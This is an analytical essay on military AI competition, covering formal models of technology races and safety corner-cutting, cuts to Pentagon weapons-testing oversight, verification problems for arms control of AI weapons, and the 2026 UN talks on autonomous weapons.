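The United States similarly overestimated its rival in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was well ahead, but it kept building and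 eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its own force in the 1960s.

So the slower side looked fast, the faster side sped up, and the slower side raced to catch up. Better information came within about four years but didn't stop the build-up. Satellites could count launch pads, but they can't show how much a brigade trusts its targeting software. More information isn't always calming, since in some formal models of races, states that know more about each other's progress take more risks.

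Governments may also deliberately exaggerate how much they have automated. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) gave more than 100 members of the British Parliament and over 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Some read that a computer would launch the weapons automatically, and others read that humans would decide. The public was 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. Members of Parliament didn't find it more believable on average, but they were 9 points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated.

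These effects are modest and come from a hypothetical crisis, but they give a government a reason to claim more automation than it has. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the claim would be hard to check, because no state will show a rival its source code.

Some exaggeration is meant for a domestic audience. Scharre notes that American officials often stress speed because they have to push AI through a slow bureaucracy. Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, wrote in 2020 that the country "must wake up fast". The slower the bureaucracy, the more reason its leaders have to talk this way, and foreign governments hear them too. An army's reluctance to use AI could make its government sound more aggressive about AI, although no study seems to have tested this.

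A government that finds its forces lagging can quickly sign contracts, give everyone an account and order troops to experiment, but giving soldiers a reason to trust the system takes longer because it requires tests, training and experience. Purchases and announcements, which rivals can see, will therefore come first. Regular use, which rivals mostly can't see, will come later, if at all, so rivals react to faster adoption than has taken place. Surveys suggest that voters would accept such a rush more readily than officers would, since news of a rival's AI raised public support for AI weapons but left American officers' trust unchanged.

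### What a secure nuclear arsenal changes

A state's fear of falling behind also depends on what protects it if it does. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that the most important protection for nuclear powers is a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The more confident a state is that its weapons would survive, the less likely it should be to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. In the assurance game, a secure arsenal raises L, because a state that can still deter an attack loses less by falling behind in AI.

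A state without that confidence may fear decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders before they can order a response. An automated system can respond even after the leaders are dead, and the Soviet Union designed one called Perimeter for this purpose. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to lower-level officers. Historians disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed. Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear states such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find such automation more tempting than the United States does.

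Trust in the machine still matters in this account at particular moments. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people first overrate a new technology, then underrate it after accidents even as it improves, and finally learn what it can do. He calls the middle stage a "trust gap", meaning a gap between people's opinion of a technology and its real quality, not a gap between rivals. The first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear warning. In 1983 a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly distrusted it and reported a malfunction. Too little trust can also be harmful, since a good algorithm might expose a false alarm sooner, but Horowitz suggests that slightly too much doubt may be a useful safeguard in nuclear warning.

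AI may itself weaken a state's confidence in its second strike, because drones and sensors that share data could help an attacker find mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will work soon, because launchers move before a strike arrives and tracking submarines would take an enormous number of sensors. But the fear of losing a second strike may be enough to make a government act, and Scharre thinks this fear is partly why China is expanding its arsenal. If so, confidence in a second strike can't fully explain how states use AI, because AI partly determines that confidence.

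Russia is also hard to explain by second-strike confidence alone. It has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and should feel safe, but it has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz explains this by Russia's weak conventional forces, which make it rely more on nuclear weapons. He also argues that autocrats who distrust their own officers may want fewer people between themselves and a launch. Both explanations are plausible, but each adds another cause, and there are only nine nuclear states on which to test all three. Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet on how militaries will put AI into their nuclear systems.

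His theory has an odd implication for China, which Schwartz and Horowitz expect to go from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. The build-up will alarm Washington, but if it makes China confident that its missiles would survive an attack, China should have less reason to automate any part of a launch decision.

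## Does racing lead militaries to cut corners on safety?

Racing seems to make governments accept more risk with military AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the Pentagon that moving too slowly was the greater danger, and by then the office that oversees weapons testing had lost about half its civilian posts. There is much less evidence that haste has made an AI system fail in combat. Formal models give reasons to expect such failures, and to think that trust between states can reduce the danger, as can soldiers' distrust of the systems they have to use.

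### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The model was designed for a race to build the first very powerful AI, but it can apply to any technology race in which the first to finish gains a large advantage. Each team, which could be a state, has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

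The winner's technology works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, the outcome is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two states compete, µ and e are both 1, and neither state knows how capable either of them is. A state that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε. Winning is worth s more than losing, because the rival's success is worth nothing to the state, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by εs. Lower safety also reduces that payoff by ε/2, because the state wins half the time and each win is now ε more likely to end in disaster. The two effects balance when s = 1/2. Each state therefore takes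 half the possible precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time. For n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

Now suppose both states know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it with safety just under s − 0.3. The laggard gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it will do this whenever s is above 0.3. The leader therefore keeps its safety down to 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e. Two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 are 1/3 apart on average, so the average chance of disaster is 2/3, which is higher than when the states knew less about each other.

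Halving enmity makes the race safer whatever the two states know:

| What each state knows | Chance of disaster at e = 1 | Chance of disaster at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Trust between states matters because it can lower enmity, meaning how much a state would suffer if its rival won. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Kydd defines trust as a belief about whether a rival would cooperate, so enmity isn't quite its opposite. But a government that expects its rival to use a victory with restraint has less to fear from losing.

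The model probably exaggerates the danger for ordinary weapons. Rival armies don't compete for a single prize, and a faulty drone mostly harms the army that flies it and any civilians nearby, and may even help the enemy. So a state has less reason to fear a reckless rival and more reason to test its own weapons, although both governments may give little weight to civilian harm.

The finding that information is dangerous also depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies races that differ in decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of victory. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close drastically reduce safety. On balance, races are less risky when everyone's capabilities are public than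 when each state knows only its own, except when decisiveness is high. A slight advantage in software seldom decides a war, so openness would probably make competition over ordinary military AI safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues point to earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and too little in safety. An army that adopts AI slowly but appears to adopt it quickly could have this effect on its rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI firms and finds that a longer delay in seeing a rival's progress makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly, because the cheater can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

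### When a safer weapon makes a race more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, add the option of waiting. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period, each state can wait or field some version of it. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits until it has mastered the technology can field it without risk, but its rival may have won by then.

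In this model, making the most powerful version safer can backfire through risk compensation. In one example with low enmity, both states always field the most powerful version available to them if each use carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, a state that is behind holds off. Above 20 percent, neither state fields its most powerful version, provided that the two settle on the safest pattern of behavior open to them. Cutting the risk from just over 20 percent to just under 17 would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using something they had been too cautious to use. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the danger.

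The same thing could happen with targeting software. Suppose a program misidentifies one target in five, so a commander has a person check every result, and that person catches nine errors in ten. Out of 100 targets, two errors get through. If engineers then improve the program until it misidentifies one target in twenty, and the commander lets it fire without a check, five errors in 100 get through.

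Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than a race with a clear leader. The laggard waits if enmity is only moderate or if it is too weak to have much chance of winning. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners to win, and the leader may take more risks in response. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. A state with good engineers could easily become such a laggard if its soldiers don't use the AI it has.

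Governments have taken such gambles before. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to build and use the bomb partly to the fear that Germany was developing one. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so the race with Germany can't fully explain why the physicists went ahead with it.

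### How soldiers' distrust limits corner-cutting

These models treat a state as a single decision-maker, but the government decides how much to test a weapon and soldiers use it. Soldiers who won't rely on a system until it has passed enough trials impose a minimum on the safety level s. If they refuse to use anything below 0.8, their government gains nothing by cutting safety to 0.5. In the two-state race where neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, a minimum of 0.8 on both sides reduces the chance of disaster from 50 to 20 percent.

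A safety floor on only one side also helps. In the race where the leader is 0.3 ahead and the chance of disaster is 70 percent, suppose only the laggard's soldiers insist on a safety level of 0.8. The leader can then take every precaution and still win, so the chance of disaster falls to zero. If only the leader's soldiers insist on it, the laggard can win with safety just under 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to about 50 percent. But the leader then loses a race it would otherwise have won, which gives its government a strong reason to overrule its soldiers.

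Distrust sets such a floor only where soldiers can decline a system and know how thoroughly it was tested. The West Point cadets seem to have something like this floor, since they followed a tested adviser much more readily than an untested one. Soldiers who launch a munition may know nothing about the software inside it, in which case their distrust can't protect them.

### "Speed wins"

Most public evidence on whether governments cut corners on safety concerns the United States, partly because the US government publishes audits of its own military. This makes the Pentagon's failings easier to see than Russia's or China's.

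Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, in a January 9 memorandum. He describes military AI as a race, concludes that "speed wins", and says that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, but it usually means how well an AI system does what people intend.

Several orders put this into practice:

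- Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a main criterion for future purchases.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in law.
- Officials must report each month on how fast the leading projects are moving.
- Measures of how much people use an AI system, and of its effect on missions, will largely decide whether it keeps its funding.

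Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers", in a sentence that mentions testing and certification along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. This could mean speeding up tests or removing them. The strategy does not cancel the tests that the law requires, and calls for constant experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days. But 30 days leaves little time to learn how a new model behaves in military work.

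This is the clearest evidence that racing pressure affects safety decisions, because Hegseth gives the race as the reason for accepting more risk. The pressure continued in June, when Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

### How much testing did the Pentagon cut?

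Hegseth had already shrunk the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees weapons tests. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week, with a promised saving of more than $300 million a year. The order gives no percentages. Steckler puts the cut at nearly 74 percent of staff and 80 percent of the budget, and Senator Warren's office (2025) gave almost the same figures, but Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reported a staff cut of about half.

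The difference seems to come mostly from the starting figure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a table of the office's civilian posts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). A Defense News article about the same audit, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), gives a higher starting figure.

| Source | Before | After | Cut |
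|---|---|---|---|
| Defense One | 94 staff | 45, including 15 military | 52% |
| GAO | 89 civilian posts | 30 | 66% |
| Defense News | 126 civilian posts | 30 | 76% |

*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) reports that the office also lost between 100 and 200 contractors and had spent about $389 million so far that fiscal year. A saving of $300 million is 77 percent of that, so Steckler's budget figure is about right. Some of the posts later came back, and GAO counted 45 civilian posts in January 2026, half the number before the cut.

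The office checks the military services' tests. Former officials told Defense One that the cut might weaken this second check without affecting safety. GAO was more worried. The office's staff told GAO's auditors that they now had more programs to watch, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing and others had merged or ended. Defense News reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track purchasing route. It also reports that one of the two units the office closed had handled emerging technologies. The auditors found a higher risk of weapons reaching troops with undetected faults, but no confirmed case.

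Racing is at most part of the reason for this cut. The May 2025 order doesn't mention AI or any rival, and gives efficiency, savings and faster delivery of weapons as the reasons for the change. Hegseth gave a fuller argument that November: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon would rather buy some weapons that perform poorly than leave soldiers without weapons they need.

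### Three of ten posts

The Pentagon once saw safety as a way to adopt AI faster. Its 2022 plan for "Responsible AI" aimed to make AI systems safe and trustworthy so that people would hesitate less to use them, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October audit. The Pentagon's chief AI office has a division tasked with building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring.

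The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled only three of its ten Responsible AI posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each filled post, although the services do much of the work themselves. A council that coordinates the program did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog's account of the audit. Officials from four parts of the department said they ran into problems during those months that the council could have helped with.

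The council's lapse began before Hegseth took office, so the new strategy can't have caused it. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Neglecting older safeguards while busy with the newest technology may be a more common way to cut corners than deciding to accept risk. The Pentagon has accepted the auditors' recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage. But Hegseth's strategy redefined "Responsible AI" to emphasize models that give objective answers and come without suppliers' limits on lawful military use.

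Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has lasted longer. Steckler calls it one of the few Biden-era AI policies that the Trump administration hasn't rescinded, but the Pentagon had to update it by September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline or what it changed.

Definitions could matter as much as the rules, because a weapon that doesn't count as "autonomous" is exempt from the requirements for autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the existing definitions need only an update, although people disagree about what the term covers. Congress may also step in. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but the panel's approval alone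 does not make them law.

### What is known about Minab

During the war with Iran, an airstrike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 175 children and teachers. In August 2026 Steckler described the strike as under formal investigation. US commanders used the Maven targeting system in that war, so AI could have contributed to the strike, but no inquiry appears to have published a finding on whether it did. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, insists that they follow the law of armed conflict "to a T".

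Several errors could have led to the strike. Software may have misidentified the building or passed on an old record of its use. A person may have approved the target too quickly, or chosen it without any help from AI. Only misidentification is mainly a problem for software testers. Avoiding old records requires better data, and avoiding hurried approvals requires fewer targets or more people to check them. Until investigators say which error occurred, the strike isn't evidence that the Pentagon tested its AI too little, or that it tested enough.

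### Delay costs lives too

Defenders of faster fielding argue that soldiers die while they wait for a better weapon, and that long trials don't guarantee a good one. The Navy's Fire Scout helicopter went through six years of development and assessment. Steckler reports that accidents in 2020 then grounded the fleet for months, and that the Navy decided in 2024 to give up the aircraft. Testing is also expensive. It accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons, according to a RAND study that Steckler cites.

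Whether a trial is worth the wait depends on how much harm an undetected fault could do. Suppose that a weapon saves v lives a month once it is in use and that a trial takes T months. The weapon has a serious fault with probability q, the trial catches the fault with probability k, and the fault would otherwise cost D lives. The trial saves more lives than it costs if

kqD > vT.

As an invented example, if each month of delay leads to 10 deaths, the system has a 20 percent chance of a fault, and a trial has an 80 percent chance of catching it, then a six-month trial saves lives overall only if D, the number of deaths the fault would cause, is above 375. For a two-week trial, the threshold is about 31. A faulty attack drone rarely causes that many deaths, because its pilots soon stop using it, so Ukraine's very short trials make sense. A fault in the software that defends a fleet, or in a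 model that recommends thousands of targets, could easily cause more than 375.

In peacetime v is close to zero, so the argument from delay depends on how likely a war is to start before the trial ends. Hegseth asks officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which amounts to using the wartime value of v even in peacetime.

Rushing also doesn't always save time. The missile defense system THAAD began testing in 1995, and after years of failed tests its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The system reached the field in 2008.

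Field experience can replace only some trials. An office worker soon notices when a chatbot drafts bad memos, but rare errors are much harder to find. To be 95 percent confident that a system errs less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 cases in a row without an error, and someone has to know the right answer in each. If Maven's users processed the 5,000 targets a day they reportedly can, an error rate of one in 1,000 would still produce five wrong targets a day.

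### From failures to distrust and back

If weak testing leads to failures, and failures make soldiers distrust AI, then a government that cuts corners could adopt AI more slowly. The invented adoption curve from the theory of military innovation illustrates this. With 5 percent of units using a system at the start and a growth rate of 0.6, half the units use it after 4.9 years. A year of extra testing beforehand delays this to 5.9 years. Suppose instead that the government skips the extra year and a serious accident happens in year four, when 37 percent of units use the system. Half of those units stop using it, and the growth rate falls to 0.4. It then takes 7.7 years in total for half the units to use the system. On average, skipping the tests saves time only if the chance of such an accident is below about 35 percent.

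The evidence for these steps is uneven. The best example of weak testing leading to failure is the Switchblade, an attack drone that the Pentagon bought in its Replicator program. Steckler writes that its limited initial testing left it unprepared for the heavy jamming in Ukraine, where it performed poorly. People who trust AI at first tend to lose some of that trust when they see it make mistakes. Distrust slowed use when a warship captain put off an AI update, but apparently no failure had caused that distrust.

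Accidents do not always slow the adoption of AI. Soldiers may blame one product and switch to another, as Ukrainian drone units do, which hurts the manufacturer but not adoption. An army may also keep a system despite fatal accidents if it has nothing better. The U.S. Army still uses Patriot more than twenty years after the system killed friendly troops in Iraq. Nobody can blame AI for an accident unless investigators establish that it played a part, and in the Minab case they have published no such finding.

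Distrust can improve testing only if it also reaches the people who decide how much testing to do, which took years with the Army's Shadow drones. Hegseth's strategy could make distrust harder to detect because it ties funding partly to how much people use an AI system. A commander who wants to keep a program funded, or to look modern, has a reason to make sure soldiers log in. Their use would then look like trust, and the Pentagon might conclude that it had tested enough.

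## Does trust make arms control for military AI possible?

Rivals that trusted each other very little have signed arms agreements, usually because each side could check whether the other complied. Military AI offers few chances to check compliance, because an agreement would have to limit software and how soldiers use it. Trust between governments could make up for some of what inspectors can't see, but it would not remove every obstacle, because some governments don't want limits.

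### Enough inspection, but not too much

An arms race that leaves neither side safer wastes both sides' money, so rivals should often prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they seldom make one. Inspectors have to see enough of a state's forces to be sure that it is complying, but not so much that what they learn would help an enemy attack it. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to sites connected with Saddam Hussein's own security, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on his guards.

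An invented example shows how trust can stand in for inspection. Suppose that a state is considering an agreement with a rival. If both comply, the agreement is worth 10 to the state. If the rival cheats and gets away with it, the state loses 40. If inspectors catch the rival, the state walks away with 0. Inspectors also learn about the state's own forces, which costs it c. Let t be the state's trust in its rival, meaning the probability that the rival will comply, and d the probability that inspectors catch a cheat. Signing pays if

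10t − 40(1 − t)(1 − d) − c ≥ 0, or t ≥ (40(1 − d) + c) / (50 − 40d).

| Agreement | Chance of catching a cheat (d) | Cost of exposure (c) | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any limit, without inspection | 0% | 0 | 80% |
| Limit on missile silos, which satellites can count | 100% | 2 | 20% |
| Limit on software, with audits that miss half the cheating | 50% | 2 | 73% |
| The same, with audits that reveal more | 50% | 6 | 87% |

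A state could sign the limit on silos with a rival it expects to cheat. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites in this way to check their 1972 limits on missiles. A limit on software would require almost as much trust with inspectors as without them. In the last row, the state would do better to drop the audits, because the harm from what they reveal outweighs their benefit.

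### Why software is hard to check

An engineer could update a drone whose pilot picks the target so that software picks it instead, using the same airframe, camera and computer. An inspector who examined the drone would therefore know little about what it could do after an update.

Reading the code would tell the inspector more, but it would also show a rival how to fool the drone. Even complete access wouldn't show whether a state was obeying a rule on human control, because that rule is about what people do. An inspector watching the Patriot operators who approved friendly-fire launches in 2003 would have seen people following the rule. A crew could also follow the rule during a visit and switch to automatic mode afterwards.

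Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggested in 2022 that states could limit physical features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as a vehicle's size, range or payload. Checking compliance would not require looking at the software. But a limit on range could also restrict remotely piloted aircraft that many armies depend on, while missing the small attack drones in which Ukraine and Russia have pushed autonomy furthest. Proposals to track advanced chips in data centers have a similar gap, because they suit very large models better than software that runs on a small drone.

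In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check afterward how armies had used their weapons. For each strike, the military would store a record of what the operator saw and did, and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. An international body would hold only the hashes. If a strike were disputed, investigators could request that one record and check it against its hash.

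Investigators could also pick records at random. If a fraction v of strikes broke the rule, the chance that k random records include at least one violation is

1 − (1 − v)^k.

In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, roughly the number in the first weeks of the Iran war, investigators who checked 60 randomly chosen records would have a 95 percent chance of finding a violation if 5 percent of the strikes broke the rule. They would see fewer than one in 200 records, and the state could keep the rest secret.

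This works only if the records are honest and complete. A state could leave out its illegal strikes, and investigators would then have to find wreckage and trace it to an unrecorded attack. Jamming can cut the link before a drone strikes, so there may be no video of its final seconds. A record also shows that an operator pressed a button, but not whether the operator thought about it first, although a habit of approving targets within two seconds would strongly suggest otherwise. No rival states appear to have tried such a scheme, even in an exercise, so nobody knows how often it would catch cheating.

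### Must trust come first?

David Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, thinks better verification would not help much. Trachtenberg argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability, while its adversaries want to overturn the order that stability preserves. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, is less pessimistic but also thinks adversaries' reasons for negotiating at all deserve attention before the details of enforcement.

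The Cold War suggests that governments with opposed aims can still reach agreements. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that governments have pursued through arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side) and finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. A government can want any of these things without thinking well of its rival.

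The Incidents at Sea Agreement, also from 1972, required even less goodwill. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships harassed each other at close range, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on consecutive days. Either navy could have mistaken harassment for an attack. US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow. It barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels, required them to signal their maneuvers, and committed the two navies to meet regularly to review what had gone wrong.

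The agreement limited no weapons, and it needed no inspectors because a captain could see where the other ship's guns were pointing. In the formula, d is then close to 1 and c is close to 0, so t can also be close to 0. The navies kept meeting through the tensions of the early 1980s, and officers who deal with each other every year presumably learn whom they can trust. But the agreement covered only the high seas. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that were asserting a right of passage through Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union.

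Agreements can therefore build trust, provided that the first one requires very little trust. The difficulty for military AI is finding commitments that rivals can verify.

### Confidence-building measures for military AI

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 that states adopt an incidents agreement for autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Other proposals include publishing test procedures and setting up hotlines. The proposals differ widely in what they would let other states see.

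| Measure | What a rival could check |
|---|---|
| Rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near foreign forces | Most of it, by watching them |
| Advance notice of large exercises with autonomous systems | Whether the exercise matches the notice |
| Published standards for testing | The standards, but not whether testers follow them |
| A hotline for AI incidents | Whether anyone answers |
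| A promise that humans will make nuclear launch decisions | Almost nothing |

Rules of behavior come closest to the model of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They would also give engineers specific things to test, such as whether an uncrewed boat recognizes a warship's signals and keeps its distance. But the boat has no captain aboard to explain its actions. If it ignores a signal, the other navy has to guess whether it has a fault, has lost its communications link or is following orders. After a software update, two years of good behavior might also no longer show how the boat will act.

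A hotline is meant to shorten the time rivals spend guessing at each other's intentions. Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing, warns that amid deep mistrust between major powers, one side could easily misread a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation. A quick call might prevent that if both sides are willing to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defense chiefs, and China declined.

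### The UN talks miss their treaty

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as land mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", in the words of a United Nations document, so the experts could discuss rules without deciding whether they would be binding. This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to a briefing by its leadership, the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, and the group's report was due by the end of 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding treaty.

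The experts met their deadline, adopting a report by consensus on September 4 after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the group's work at a September meeting recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that the laws of war apply, and requires human judgment and control, with measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate welcomed the report but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take.

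The review conference in November was to decide what to do with these elements. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the proposed mandate weakened over the week.

| Time | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
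| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate an instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it binds them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* shows that most members wanted a binding instrument.

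Distrust of a rival doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, at least in public. Russia said that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Neither reported position rested on a fear that others would cheat. In the terms of the assurance game, both governments look like they would rather have the weapons than see everyone go without them. Ukraine says Russia already uses such drones, which would give Russia an obvious reason for that preference. Private fears about cheating may still lie behind the legal arguments, since a state that expects its rival to cheat has little reason to negotiate.

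Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons must now pursue it outside the CCW. States took this route with land mines, signing a ban in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. The ban greatly reduced the use and trade of mines. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared their neighbor Russia, which had never joined. An autonomous weapons treaty without the main military powers could lose members for the same reason.

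### Summits and a declaration

Governments have also tried voluntary principles, which need no consensus. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an arms race, both endorsed its closing text. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, the United States endorsed the text but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. Military use of AI has grown over the same period.

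The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. Endorsing states promise to test military AI throughout its service life, to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, and to train personnel to avoid automation bias. An early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

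The declaration isn't binding and has no inspectors, so an endorsement is weak evidence of how a state behaves. The United States launched it, yet in early 2026 had left most of the Pentagon's Responsible AI posts empty. The declaration may still be useful among allies, who need common standards to fight together and who share more information than rivals do.

### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

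The two governments describe their talks differently. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes China's account of the September meeting, in which Xi said the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump had posted a few hours earlier that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

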